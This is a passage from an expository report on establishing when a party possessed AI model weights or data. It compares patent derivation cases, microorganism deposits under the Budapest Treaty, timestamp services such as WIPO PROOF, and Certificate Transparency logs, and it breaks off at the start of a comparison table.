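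These numbers don't show that theft is rare. Miller Canfield's *Patent Derivation Proceedings Offer a First-to-File Exception* (2025) warns that proving theft is expensive and success is far from certain. The procedure is also slow, partly because the Board waits to act until the petitioner's own claim would otherwise qualify for a patent.

The second case was about a wound ointment. Marc Selner, a podiatrist, and Bradley Burnam worked for companies that shared an office. They wanted to mix an antiseptic into petroleum jelly without the usual additives, which can irritate skin. The solution was to heat the two ingredients separately to different temperatures. Selner applied for a patent on 4 August 2017, and Burnam's new company, Global Health Solutions, applied four days later. The company then asked the Board to find that Selner had taken the idea from Burnam.

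The evidence centred on emails from 14 February 2014. Selner described the method to Burnam at 12:55 p.m., and Burnam described it to Selner by 4:04 p.m. A law clerk exported the messages from Selner's AOL account, and nobody disputed that they were genuine. The Board also noticed that Burnam's wording resembled Selner's. Two months later, Burnam wrote to Selner's daughter about the "magic goo" that her father had invented.

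The Board ruled for Selner because he had the idea first. The Federal Circuit reviewed the decision in August 2025, its first appeal in such a case, and Judge Stark held that the Board had applied the wrong test. A petitioner has to show that they conceived the invention and communicated it to the other person before that person filed. The first filer can rebut this by proving that they conceived it independently before receiving the communication, even if the petitioner conceived it earlier. The Board's error was harmless, because proof that Selner had the idea before Burnam also showed that Selner had not taken it from Burnam.

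Global Health Solutions objected that Selner's emails were merely his own statements. Stark replied that AOL's server, not Selner, had generated the times and addresses. The company also argued that the emails proved only that Selner possessed the idea, not that he had conceived it. Stark found that the Board had considered the whole record and had enough evidence of conception. A timestamp alone cannot distinguish possession from conception, because Selner's email would have carried the same time if Burnam had explained the method to him earlier that morning.

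The case took eight years from petition to appeal ruling. It left open how strong a petitioner's proof must be, because both sides had accepted the ordinary civil standard. Crowell & Moring's *If You’re Not First, You’re Last* (2025) points out that the first filer has an advantage in such cases because the other side must produce evidence first.

### Priority in a model log

A log could apply a similar rule by treating whoever first enters a model's hash as its maker, but the rule would suit models less well than inventions. Inventors can easily reach the same idea separately, and a filing date is a practical way to choose between them. Separate training runs will almost never produce identical weights, unless one developer deliberately repeats another's exactly reproducible training. If two parties claim the same weights, one of them almost certainly got the file from the other, and a filing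 date cannot resolve that kind of dispute over derivation.

A rule that favors whoever logs a hash first would also encourage theft. An employee who copied a model's weights before its launch could log their hash before the developer did, and the developer would then have to prove the theft. The employee would need only the file to make this claim, while a patent applicant has to explain the invention to the public.

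Developers could protect themselves by logging a hash of each checkpoint during training. As with a witnessed notebook, the dates would depend on someone other than the developer. A thief who had only the finished weights might invent a series of earlier checkpoints, as in the attacks on proof-of-learning, but could not give them log dates from before the theft.

A developer who had logged nothing would need other evidence, as Global Health Solutions did. If the weights were public, the developer could easily show that the rival had been able to download them. If the weights were secret, the developer might have to rely on emails or records of who had opened the files. Miller Canfield advises inventors to file before they discuss an invention with partners or customers. A developer could likewise log a model's hash before sending the weights to a contractor or a hosting company.

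## Depositing microorganisms for patents

A patent applicant has to explain an invention in writing well enough for another specialist to repeat it. Inventors who work with living things often can't. WIPO (2015), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of a soil organism improved through mutation and selection. Another scientist following the inventor's instructions exactly would start from different soil and get different mutations. Many countries therefore accept or require a living sample, which the inventor deposits with a culture collection, a laboratory that stores microbes and supplies them to others.

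Some courts hesitated to accept deposits. In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an inventor who wanted a patent on a new baker's yeast had to describe a repeatable way of producing it and could not deposit a sample instead. The court changed its position in 1987, in a case about a rabies virus. The earlier view had some merit, because a person with a sample can grow more of the organism without learning how to create another one like it.

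Model weights raise a similar problem, because other people usually can't reproduce them even with the code, the settings and the training data. Printing all 6.7 billion numbers in Llama 2 7B would only put the file in another form. If outsiders are to examine a model years later, somebody has to keep the file. One option is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the file and releases it under agreed conditions, roughly as culture collections have done with microorganisms for decades.

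### How a deposit works

Before the Budapest Treaty, an inventor who wanted patents in ten countries might have needed to make ten deposits. Governments signed the treaty in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. Each member state now recognises a deposit at any approved collection, or depositary, in any country. According to WIPO's *Budapest System*, people also deposit cells, tissue cultures and plasmids (small rings of DNA) under the treaty.

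The treaty and WIPO's current regulations set out the procedure:

1. **Approval.** A government assures WIPO that a collection on its territory is impartial, properly equipped and permanent. WIPO checks that the paperwork is complete and announces the approval.
2. **Delivery.** The inventor sends the microbe with signed instructions for growing, storing and testing it, and promises not to withdraw it during the storage period. The regulations recommend a scientific description or name but don't require one.
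3. **Receipt.** The depositary issues a signed receipt with an identifying number and a date. The date is the day the microbe arrived, even if the depositary accepted it later.
4. **Viability test.** The depositary promptly checks that the sample is alive. It repeats the test at reasonable intervals and whenever the depositor asks.
5. **Storage.** The depositary keeps the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. Patents generally last 20 years, so the sample should still be available when anyone may use the invention.

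A depositary may confirm that a deposit exists only to someone entitled to a sample. The depositor can get a sample at any time and can authorise others to receive one. A patent office can get one for use in its own proceedings. Anyone else normally has to wait until the office publishes the application, usually 18 months after filing, and certifies that they are legally entitled to a sample. After granting a patent, the office can send the depositary the deposit's number, and the depositary then supplies a sample to anyone who asks. The depositary tells the depositor who received each sample.

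Applicants for European patents can restrict access further by requiring that samples go only to an independent expert until the office grants the patent. A competitor can ask the expert to run tests but can't get the microbe itself.

### Many deposits and few outside requests

WIPO counts 92 member states. WIPO's *International Depositary Authorities under Article 7 of the Budapest Treaty* (2025) lists 52 depositaries in October 2025, and an Indonesian one joined in February 2026. Depositors sent in 9,808 microorganisms in 2022, about twice as many as in 2012. These figures come from WIPO's *关于布达佩斯体系运作情况的活动报告* (2024), a report on how the system is working, which also shows who received samples:

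| Recipient | Samples in 2017 | Samples in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The depositor, or someone the depositor authorised | 1,243 | 1,377 |
| Others with a legal right to a sample | 467 | 287 |
| Patent offices | 5 | 87 |

Depositaries took in almost 70,000 microorganisms from 2012 to 2022. In 2022, outsiders using their legal right therefore obtained about one sample for every 240 of those deposits, although some of the patent applications were not yet public. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Suggestions on the value realization of patent microbial resources in China* that China was among the world leaders in deposits but supplied samples at a far lower rate than other countries. They regard this as a loss to Chinese research and industry. Supplying so few samples also means that few people independent of the depositor are able to notice a faulty deposit.

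### When a sample dies

If a depositary can't supply samples, it must promptly tell the depositor, who may send a replacement. Under WIPO's text of the treaty, the replacement keeps the original deposit date if the microbe was alive according to every earlier viability statement and the depositor sends the replacement within three months of being told.

Suppose a company deposits a yeast on 1 March and applies for a patent on 10 March. The yeast passes its first test, but nine years later the depositary finds that it has died and informs the company on 1 June. If the company delivers a fresh culture by 1 September, patent offices treat the new culture as if it had arrived on the original 1 March.

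If the yeast had failed the first test, its replacement would count only from the date it arrived. This could ruin an application in China. *Deposits of Microorganisms and Other Biological Material*, guidance from China's patent office (CNIPA), requires a deposit by the filing date, with proof that the sample is viable. The United States accepts a deposit after filing, as long as it arrives before the US patent office grants the patent.

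The depositor must also sign a statement that the new culture is the same organism as the old one. If a competitor disputes this, national law determines who has the burden of proof. At a WIPO meeting in 2023, participants suggested adding genome sequences to deposits, which would give both sides something to compare. Cultures mutate as they grow, so somebody would still have to judge how much difference to allow.

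US patent rules on failed deposits apply when a sample has died, become contaminated, or stopped doing what the patent describes. If the depositary can't supply samples and the patent owner knows this but doesn't diligently replace the deposit, the US patent office proceeds as if no deposit had ever been made. Only the written description then supports the patent, and it may not be enough for anyone to repeat the invention.

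### Live samples of the wrong organism

A viability test shows that something in the tube will grow. *The Budapest Treaty*, guidance from Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO), explains that depositaries generally test purity at the same time but don't check identity extensively. The purity test may reveal an obviously wrong species, but it is less likely to reveal the wrong strain of the right species, which could matter just as much to a patent.

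The treaty obliges member states to accept that a sample from a depositary comes from the deposited culture, but not that the inventor deposited the organism described in the patent. A log has the same weakness when a statement was false when it was entered.

Biologists have mislabelled live samples on a large scale outside the patent system. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 human cell lines thought to come from different people were probably all HeLa, a fast-growing line that began in 1951 with a tumour sample from Henrietta Lacks, an American patient. The 18 lines were alive, so they would have passed a viability test. It is harder to say how common such mistakes are among patent deposits, because WIPO publishes yearly counts of deposits and samples but not of dead, contaminated or mislabelled ones.

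### When a depositary stops work

If a depositary closes, the government that vouched for it must ensure, "to the fullest extent possible", that its samples and files go promptly to another depositary. The new depositary issues new receipts and keeps a record of the old numbers. Depositors can also pay to have a sample sent to a different depositary of their choice, or ask the closing depositary to keep what it has.

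If the transfer fails, the depositor can send a replacement to another depositary, normally within three months of being told that samples are unavailable. But if the depositor has heard nothing within six months of WIPO's public announcement of the closure, the three months count from the announcement, so the deadline has already passed. To be sure of keeping the original deposit date, a depositor has to watch WIPO's announcements, much as a publisher has to monitor Sigstore's log.

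A depositary can also become unable to provide some of its services. In March 2026 Spain gave notice that its national collection, the CECT, could not accept new deposits of certain genetically modified bacteria, fungi and other microbes, or promise prompt tests or samples of those it already held. The notice is in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The CECT's receipts remained valid, but a competitor who needed one of these microbes might have had to wait.

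According to the same notice, a depositor pays the CECT €850 once for the whole storage period and €120 for an extra viability test. Payment in advance protects the sample if the depositor goes bankrupt, though the collection has to make the money last for 30 years.

### Holding model weights in escrow

Weights would be easier to preserve than microbes in some ways and harder in others:

| | Microorganism | Model weights |
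|---|---|---|
| Copying | A new culture may mutate or become contaminated | Copies can be identical, and a hash confirms it |
| Ageing | The sample may die | Software and hardware that can run the file may disappear |
| Regular test | See whether it grows | See whether the model runs and gives the expected results |
| Replacement | The depositor signs a statement that it is the same | Anyone with the original hash can check |
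| Release | The recipient can grow more | The recipient can copy the file |

Software can become outdated within weeks. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and volunteers soon repackaged it in GGML, a format for running models on ordinary computers. On 21 August the developers of llama.cpp, the main program for running GGML files, dropped the format for a new one, GGUF. An older version of the program could still read the old files. An escrow agent should therefore store the model's vocabulary file, its settings and the program that runs it, and record what hardware it needs. If the agent later converts the weights to a newer format, it should also keep the original, because only the original will match the hash.

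The equivalent of a viability test would be to load the model every year or so and run it on a fixed set of texts. The probability it assigns to each next word should match the one recorded on the day of deposit, within a small tolerance. Comparing written answers would be unreliable on new hardware. A language model generates one word or part of a word at a time, and if the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3000, a small rounding difference can reverse their order. The rest of the answer may then be completely different.

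The agent would also need to check the file's hash, which would reveal damage that a short test might miss. Neither check would reveal that the developer had deposited the wrong model. To detect that, the agent could send the same questions to the newly deposited copy and to the developer's online service, though hidden instructions and filters on the service would complicate the comparison.

Replacing a lost file would be simpler than replacing a dead microbe. If the developer still had the weights, the escrow agent could compare the new file's hash with the one on the receipt, and nobody would need to rely on a signed statement that the files were the same. The original deposit date could stand no matter how late the replacement arrived. But if the agent had held the only copy, the file could not be replaced.

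Secrecy would require more care with weights than with microbes, because a developer that relies on keeping its weights secret can't undo a leak, while a patent owner whose microbe reaches a competitor can sue for infringement. The European arrangement for independent experts would suit weights better than sending out samples, as long as the expert worked on the agent's computers.

A public log would conflict with the rule that depositaries may not reveal whether a deposit exists. An entry under the developer's name could disclose an unannounced model. The escrow agent could instead add a random value to the receipt and log the receipt's hash under its own name. Readers of the log would see only that the agent had issued a receipt. The developer could later produce the receipt to prove the date of the deposit.

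If an escrow agent closed, developers would want it to transfer the weights and then delete every copy, a problem that culture collections mostly don't have. Proofs of retention can show that somebody still has a file, but no comparable proof can show that they have kept no copy. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several organisations would make a leftover copy useless by itself, but enough of those organisations would have to survive to reassemble the key.

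## Timestamp services from the Soleau envelope to WIPO PROOF

A developer that only wants to show when it had a model can use a timestamp service instead of having an escrow agent hold the weights. The service certifies that a document or file existed by a certain date, without checking who made it or whether its contents are true. French inventors used an official service of this kind, the Soleau envelope, before anyone designed a digital one.

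### Envelopes in France and the Benelux

INPI, the French patent and trademark office, runs the Soleau envelope. The paper version held up to seven A4 sheets, according to *Protecting and managing intellectual property* (Sasiuk and Cayssol, 2022). INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017) reports that people filed 36,731 envelopes in 2016. INPI opened an online version in December 2016. *Proving the anteriority of a non-patentable creation* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2023) reports that the paper version ended in April 2023.

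Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg share an office, BOIP, which offers a similar service called the i-DEPOT. The table compares the two services, using INPI's *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025) and BOIP's *Maintain an i-DEPOT* and *Fees*.

| | Online Soleau envelope | i-DEPOT |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder lodges | Up to 100 files totalling 2 GB, or only the files' hashes | Files, which BOIP attaches to a signed PDF certificate |
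| First storage period | 5 years | 5 or 10 years |
| Extensions | 5 years at a time, up to 20 years in total | 5 years at a time, without limit |
| Price | €15 for 5 years and 50 MB, plus €10 for each further 50 MB | From €37 for 5 years or €53 for 10 |
| If the holder doesn't renew | INPI deletes the envelope and can no longer return the files | BOIP destroys its copy, but a certificate the holder has downloaded stays valid |

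The holder is responsible for renewing on time. BOIP sends a reminder two months before an i-DEPOT expires, but a company that has changed its email address may never see it. INPI gives each depositor a random code that they need to retrieve their files, and this code does not appear in any of the paperwork.

The 13-gigabyte Llama 2 file would be too large for INPI to store, so its developer could lodge only the file's hash. The developer's browser would compute the hash, although INPI warns that a browser may be unable to process files of several tens of gigabytes. The developer would then have to keep the file unaltered at its own risk.

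A Soleau envelope can protect its holder against somebody else's patent. If a person already possessed an invention in France, in good faith, when a competitor applied to patent it, French law lets that person use it despite the patent. For example, if a workshop lodges its recipe for a new glue in 2021 and a competitor applies to patent the same glue in 2023, the envelope is good evidence that the workshop had the recipe before the application. SFORL's *Contrefaçon et possession personnelle antérieure* (2024) explains the limits of this right. Courts have sometimes required proof that the holder used the invention as well as knew about it, and the holder can transfer the right only along with the business it belongs to. The right also doesn't allow the workshop to stop anyone else from making the glue.

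The i-DEPOT has a basis in the Benelux treaty on intellectual property. BOIP expects courts throughout the EU to accept it as evidence, though each court decides how much weight to give it. The Dutch government's guide, *Protecting your idea in an i-DEPOT*, suggests using one to support a claim to copyright.

Neither a Soleau envelope nor an i-DEPOT is good evidence of who made something. Robinet's question to the French economy minister, *Question écrite n° 61391*, described the Soleau envelope as a way to identify an invention's author, but INPI lets depositors type in the owner's name themselves. The holder of an i-DEPOT can sell it to somebody else. Similarly, a hash in a log doesn't prove that whoever had the file made it.

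### A dishonest client and a dishonest service

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a digital equivalent of the witnessed notebook. Tampering with a bound notebook usually leaves traces, and an outsider has signed the pages. Because a digital file can change without a trace and the outsider might be willing to lie, their scheme had to defeat a client who alters or misdates a document, even if the timestamp service helps.

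Haber and Stornetta began with a simple scheme in which the client sends the whole file, and the service notes the date and keeps a copy. The service can then read the file, has to store it, and may lose or damage it. They then had the client send only a hash of the file. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. The client can't substitute another file later, and the service doesn't have to store anything.

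A signature doesn't prevent the service from signing a false date. To deal with this, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to its neighbours. Suppose a chemist makes request number 100 on a Monday:

1. The chemist sends the hash of a notebook page.
2. The service issues certificate 100, which contains her hash, her client number, the time, and the same details from certificate 99.
3. A publisher makes request 101. The service copies the chemist's details into the publisher's certificate and tells her who the publisher is.

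On Friday the chemist bribes the service to backdate a new page to Monday. The service would have to fit it between certificates that clients already hold, and the publisher's certificate contains the hash of the old page. Anyone who doubts the chemist can ask the publisher for certificate 101, then the next client for certificate 102, and so on. The service also couldn't issue a certificate on Monday with Friday's date, because it would need details of requests that nobody had made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

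The check fails if the publisher has lost its certificate. Haber and Stornetta therefore also described a version that links each request to the next several, so that any of the clients who made those later requests can confirm it.

A second scheme has no central service. The document's hash determines a random selection of other clients, who each sign the hash and the time. A client can't choose friends to sign, because the selection changes only if the document does. If a tenth of all clients were corrupt and each timestamp needed 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10^20 versions of the document to get only corrupt signers. The drawback is that many clients have to be available to sign at short notice.

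Haber and Stornetta also saw a use for timestamps when the date doesn't matter. If a company timestamps a list of all its documents every day, it can't secretly alter documents years later, when it learns which ones are incriminating. An AI developer could do this with daily lists of its training data, although it could still leave a book off the list on the first day.

### A hash in The New York Times

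Linked certificates are useful only if enough clients keep them. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested combining many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the resulting hash in a newspaper. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. A client who keeps the document and its inclusion proof can check them against the printed hash without records from the service or other clients.

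Surety, a company that grew out of Bellcore, has used these ideas since 1995 and has the longest-running chain of hashes, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety publishes a summary hash in The New York Times every week, according to its *Our Technology*. Photographs from 2018 show Haber holding the newspaper with the hash circled in red.

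Surety can't add a document to a week whose hash is already in print. The newspaper alone doesn't show which day that week a document arrived, so a more exact time depends on other evidence, such as neighbouring certificates. A week would be precise enough for most disputes about when a developer had a model, though not for two filings on the same day, like Bell's and Gray's. The operator of a model log could print the log's tree head in the same way, so that readers would have an old head to compare with the current log even if no auditor had saved one.

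### Twenty months of WIPO PROOF

In May 2019, WIPO's staff asked member states to fund an international timestamp service. In a paper for the budget committee, WIPO (2019) estimated the initial investment at about 1.3 million Swiss francs and expected to recover it within two to five years of the launch. Private companies and a few national offices already sold timestamps, but mainly in certain countries. In preliminary studies, WIPO had found signs of significant demand for a trusted international provider.

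WIPO PROOF opened on 27 May 2020. When WIPO announced the service, it listed AI training data among the uses, since a developer could document each new version of a dataset within seconds. The customer's browser computed a SHA-256 hash of the file and sent it to WIPO. WIPO added the time from a hardware clock, signed the result with a private key kept in a secure device, and returned a small file called a token. WIPO never received the original file, kept no register of the originals and did not judge who owned them.

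As WIPO told member states, not even WIPO could modify a token after issuing it, but this didn't rule out issuing a new token with an old date. The process WIPO described didn't link one token to the next, so somebody who controlled both the clock and the signing key could have backdated a file without contradicting any other customer's token. Customers had to trust WIPO and its audited equipment to prevent this, the kind of trust Haber and Stornetta had tried to make unnecessary.

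In October 2021 the member states decided to close the service, and it issued no tokens after 31 January 2022. WIPO said that the market had changed quickly and that it had reassessed the business case. Managing IP's *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand* also reports that WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, believed WIPO should not compete with the private sector. WIPO stopped selling tokens about four months before the earliest date by which it had expected to recover its investment.

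### Checking a token after the service has gone

WIPO promised to support existing customers for five more years. *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's intellectual property office (IPOS), gives 31 January 2027 as the last day for storing and verifying tokens. As of December 2026, customers who rely on the copies on WIPO's servers have less than two months to download them.

A token can outlast the service because it contains the file's hash, the time and WIPO's signature. WIPO has published the certificates needed to check the signature. Without contacting WIPO, anyone with the original file, the token and those certificates can use OpenSSL, a free program, to recompute the hash, compare it with the one in the token and check the signature. Customers would be wise to save the certificates in case WIPO removes them from its website.

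WIPO describes the tokens as "indefinitely valid", but a token is useless without the exact original file. The law firm CMS advised customers in *WIPO PROOF* to keep the two together. If a developer deletes someone's records from a training dataset at their request, the remaining data no longer matches the token. A token for the root of a Merkle tree over the separate records would have avoided this problem.

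Even though the service has closed, someone who stole WIPO's private key could still sign new tokens with dates from 2021, unless WIPO has destroyed the key. While the service was running, verification included checking a list of revoked certificates, but WIPO's current instructions for OpenSSL don't mention that list. Surety's customers are less exposed to key theft, because checking a document against a printed hash doesn't require a secret key.

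### Renewing timestamps as hash functions age

A timestamp can also fail because its hash function is broken, even if the institution behind it is still running. In 1991 MD4, a hash function designed by Ronald Rivest, seemed reasonably secure to Haber and Stornetta. By 1996 Hans Dobbertin had shown how to create two different files with the same MD4 hash. SHA-256 is much stronger, but it could also be broken during the decades a timestamp may have to last.

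Timestamps are unusually vulnerable to such discoveries. Payments that a bank has already authenticated with a hash function remain valid if someone later breaks the function. But a person who could construct a new file to match an old timestamp's hash could claim the old date for that file, which would cast doubt on every timestamp that relied on the function. Matching an existing hash is harder than creating two new files with the same hash, as Dobbertin did, so holders of old timestamps will probably have some warning.

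They can use that time to renew their timestamps with a stronger hash function. Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamping only the old certificate again, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later, saying that the client has to timestamp the document and the certificate together.

Suppose a developer has a token from 2021 for dataset A, and in 2035 somebody works out how to make a dataset B with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer had renewed only the token in 2030, the new timestamp would prove that the token was genuine, but the token would match both datasets. The developer could have prevented this by timestamping dataset A along with the token, using a stronger hash function, because dataset B would not match the new timestamp.

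The client has to renew the timestamp before anyone breaks the old hash function. Haber and Stornetta added, in the abstract of *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, which is about Surety's system, that the service must keep up with research on attacking hash functions. A closed service can't do that, though WIPO's former customers can take their files and tokens to another provider.

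An append-only log would be less vulnerable than WIPO PROOF to the loss of its operator, because monitors can keep complete copies of it, but an ageing hash function would be the same problem for both. The log's operator has all the entries and could rebuild the tree with a stronger function, but could not compute new hashes of weights it had never held. The developer would have to submit the new hash, in an entry that refers to the old one, while the old function was still secure. If the developer had closed by then, an escrow agent or anyone else who had kept the exact file could submit the new hash instead.

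## Certificate Transparency, an append-only log at work

Certificate Transparency has kept public append-only logs of website certificates for more than a decade. Its specification dates from June 2013 and uses the same kind of Merkle trees and proofs that engineers now propose for models. The logs handle far more entries than a model log would. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that provides free certificates, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025).

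### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers choose which authorities to trust, and any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain. Someone who gets a false certificate for google.com from one of them can impersonate Google to anyone whose internet traffic they can intercept.

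In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traces the intruder from DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June to the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. The first false certificate followed on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered 128 of them in a routine check on 19 July, revoked them, and found more over the next ten days. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem.

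DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Prins (2011) found in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that the certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. In August somebody used the certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The first known public sign was a forum post by a user in Iran who had seen a Chrome warning about it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the intruder created it.

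DigiNotar could not work out how many other false certificates existed. It kept its activity records on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with those records, so a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. DigiNotar's online service for checking certificates didn't help either, because it normally returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of.

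### How the certificate logs work

Certificate Transparency gives outsiders a record that an intruder at one authority can't edit. A new certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, traditionally within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate.
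4. The browser checks them when a user visits the site. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two promises for a certificate lasting up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two separate operators. Chrome rejects a certificate without them.
5. Monitors download the new entries and alert a domain's owner when its name appears.

An intruder at a certificate authority can still create a false certificate for google.com. But Chrome normally won't accept it unless the intruder submits it to public logs, where Google can see it.

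The browser checks the promises, not inclusion proofs, so an operator could sign a promise and never add the certificate. In the early years, when there were few operators, Google dealt with this partly by requiring every certificate to be in at least one log that Google ran. It dropped the rule in April 2022, after Chrome had begun auditing the promises (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

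### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an "extended validation" certificate, a type that involves extra checks on the applicant, and Chrome had required logging for these certificates since January. Google found the precertificate in the logs and announced the discovery within four days (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The precertificate was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think that anyone had used it against its users.

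Symantec said it had issued the precertificate during internal testing. It then disclosed 23 test certificates issued for the domains of five organisations without their knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says Google found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

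Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says Symantec issued these test certificates between April 2009 and September 2015. The logs could not have exposed most of them earlier, because Symantec did not have to log ordinary certificates. Sleevi thought wider logging might have revealed the problem sooner, and Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla discussion group reported more questionable certificates. The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision and had known about their security weaknesses for some time. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out two main stages, in which Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018 and nearly all the rest in October 2018. Chromium's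 *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

The logs supplied evidence against Symantec in 2015, but the penalty depended on the browser makers' power to make an authority's certificates worthless. The US Copyright Office has no comparable power over people who register false claims. The browser makers could also be strict because website owners could get replacement certificates from other authorities.

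### When the logs failed

On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter calculated the tree head for the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The result did not match the head that DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who operates Cert Spotter, traced the mismatch to a single wrong bit in the hash of one certificate, probably caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021). The correct and incorrect hashes, which he posted to a mailing list, begin with b7 and b6 in hexadecimal.

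DigiCert could not repair the log. Keeping the tree would have required a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can feasibly find. Correcting the hash would have required signing a second tree head for the same number of entries, which is what an operator presenting a split view does. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers phased it out. Websites that used it kept working because their certificates also carried promises from other logs. Seven earlier log failures had not affected the public either.

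A model log might survive an error like this. Inclusion proofs for the other entries would still work, so the monitors could record the faulty entry as an exception and carry on. They would have to be confident that the error was an accident, because an operator hiding an entry could offer the same excuse. The developer whose entry was damaged would need another log to prove the entry's original date.

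Other DigiCert logs failed in different ways:

- **A possible key theft.** DigiCert (2020) shut down its CT2 log because someone might have obtained the key that signed its promises.
- **Lost databases.** DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, announced the removal of logs whose databases could not be recovered. Another, Yeti 2025, suffered unrecoverable errors in 2025, according to Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.
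- **Broken promises.** On 1 August 2023, the Nessie2023 log issued promises for certificates that it then failed to add. Chrome's auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring independently detected the omission within a week. Thompson (2023), in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023*, admitted that the Chrome team could not list all the missing certificates.

A newer log design prevents most missed deadlines by adding the certificate before returning the signed response, which makes the certificate authority wait slightly longer. A model publisher would hardly notice the delay, so a model log would have little reason to issue promises to add entries later.

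Chrome's engineers monitor the logs themselves and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to transparency.dev. If they retire a log, its earlier promises still count towards the number a certificate needs, but at least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows them to remove a log at any time and for any reason. Certificate Transparency therefore relies heavily on a few browser makers, although it reduced the trust that users have to place in certificate authorities and log operators.

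Running the logs is also expensive. Let's Encrypt was spending nearly a million dollars a year on its older logs, each of which covered six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 terabytes. People who tried to download everything overloaded the databases, and when Let's Encrypt limited download speeds, monitors took longer to find false certificates. The newer design keeps the log in ordinary files, which cost less to store and serve.

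### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Devices contact the service by number, so it needs a certificate that covers the number as well as its domain names.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina said it made them for internal testing and entered the address by mistake. The certificates should have looked odd to anyone who read them, because most of the domain names they contained were unregistered and at least one certificate named a fictional company, TEST D.D.

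Fina had put the certificates in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm for about eighteen months. Fina revoked five of them within an hour of issuing them and four more after roughly three to six weeks, then kept issuing new ones. The other three, including one that had been in force for more than three months, were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum.

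Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for outside security researchers, on 2 and 3 September, and misjudged both. Its staff began to investigate after a third report appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

Cloudflare runs certificate logs of its own and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these:

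- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters, and its staff could not manually review alerts for so many names.
- Because there were so many irrelevant alerts, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

All three faults can be fixed, and Cloudflare said it was fixing them. But few organisations are better equipped than Cloudflare to monitor a log, and alerts are useful only if someone has time to investigate them. This makes the *Wilson* court's reluctance to expect monitoring from authors look more reasonable.

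Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's products trusted it by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not.

Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one" because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged. If Fina had not logged these certificates, they would still have worked in that software, and monitors would not have found them. Chrome has since introduced a rule that the authorities it trusts must log every certificate, and in June 2026 DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging. Chrome's rule would not have covered Fina, which Chrome did not trust.

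### What a model log would lack

Certificate Transparency works because several conditions hold at once, and only some of them carry over to models and training data.

| Condition | Website certificates | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
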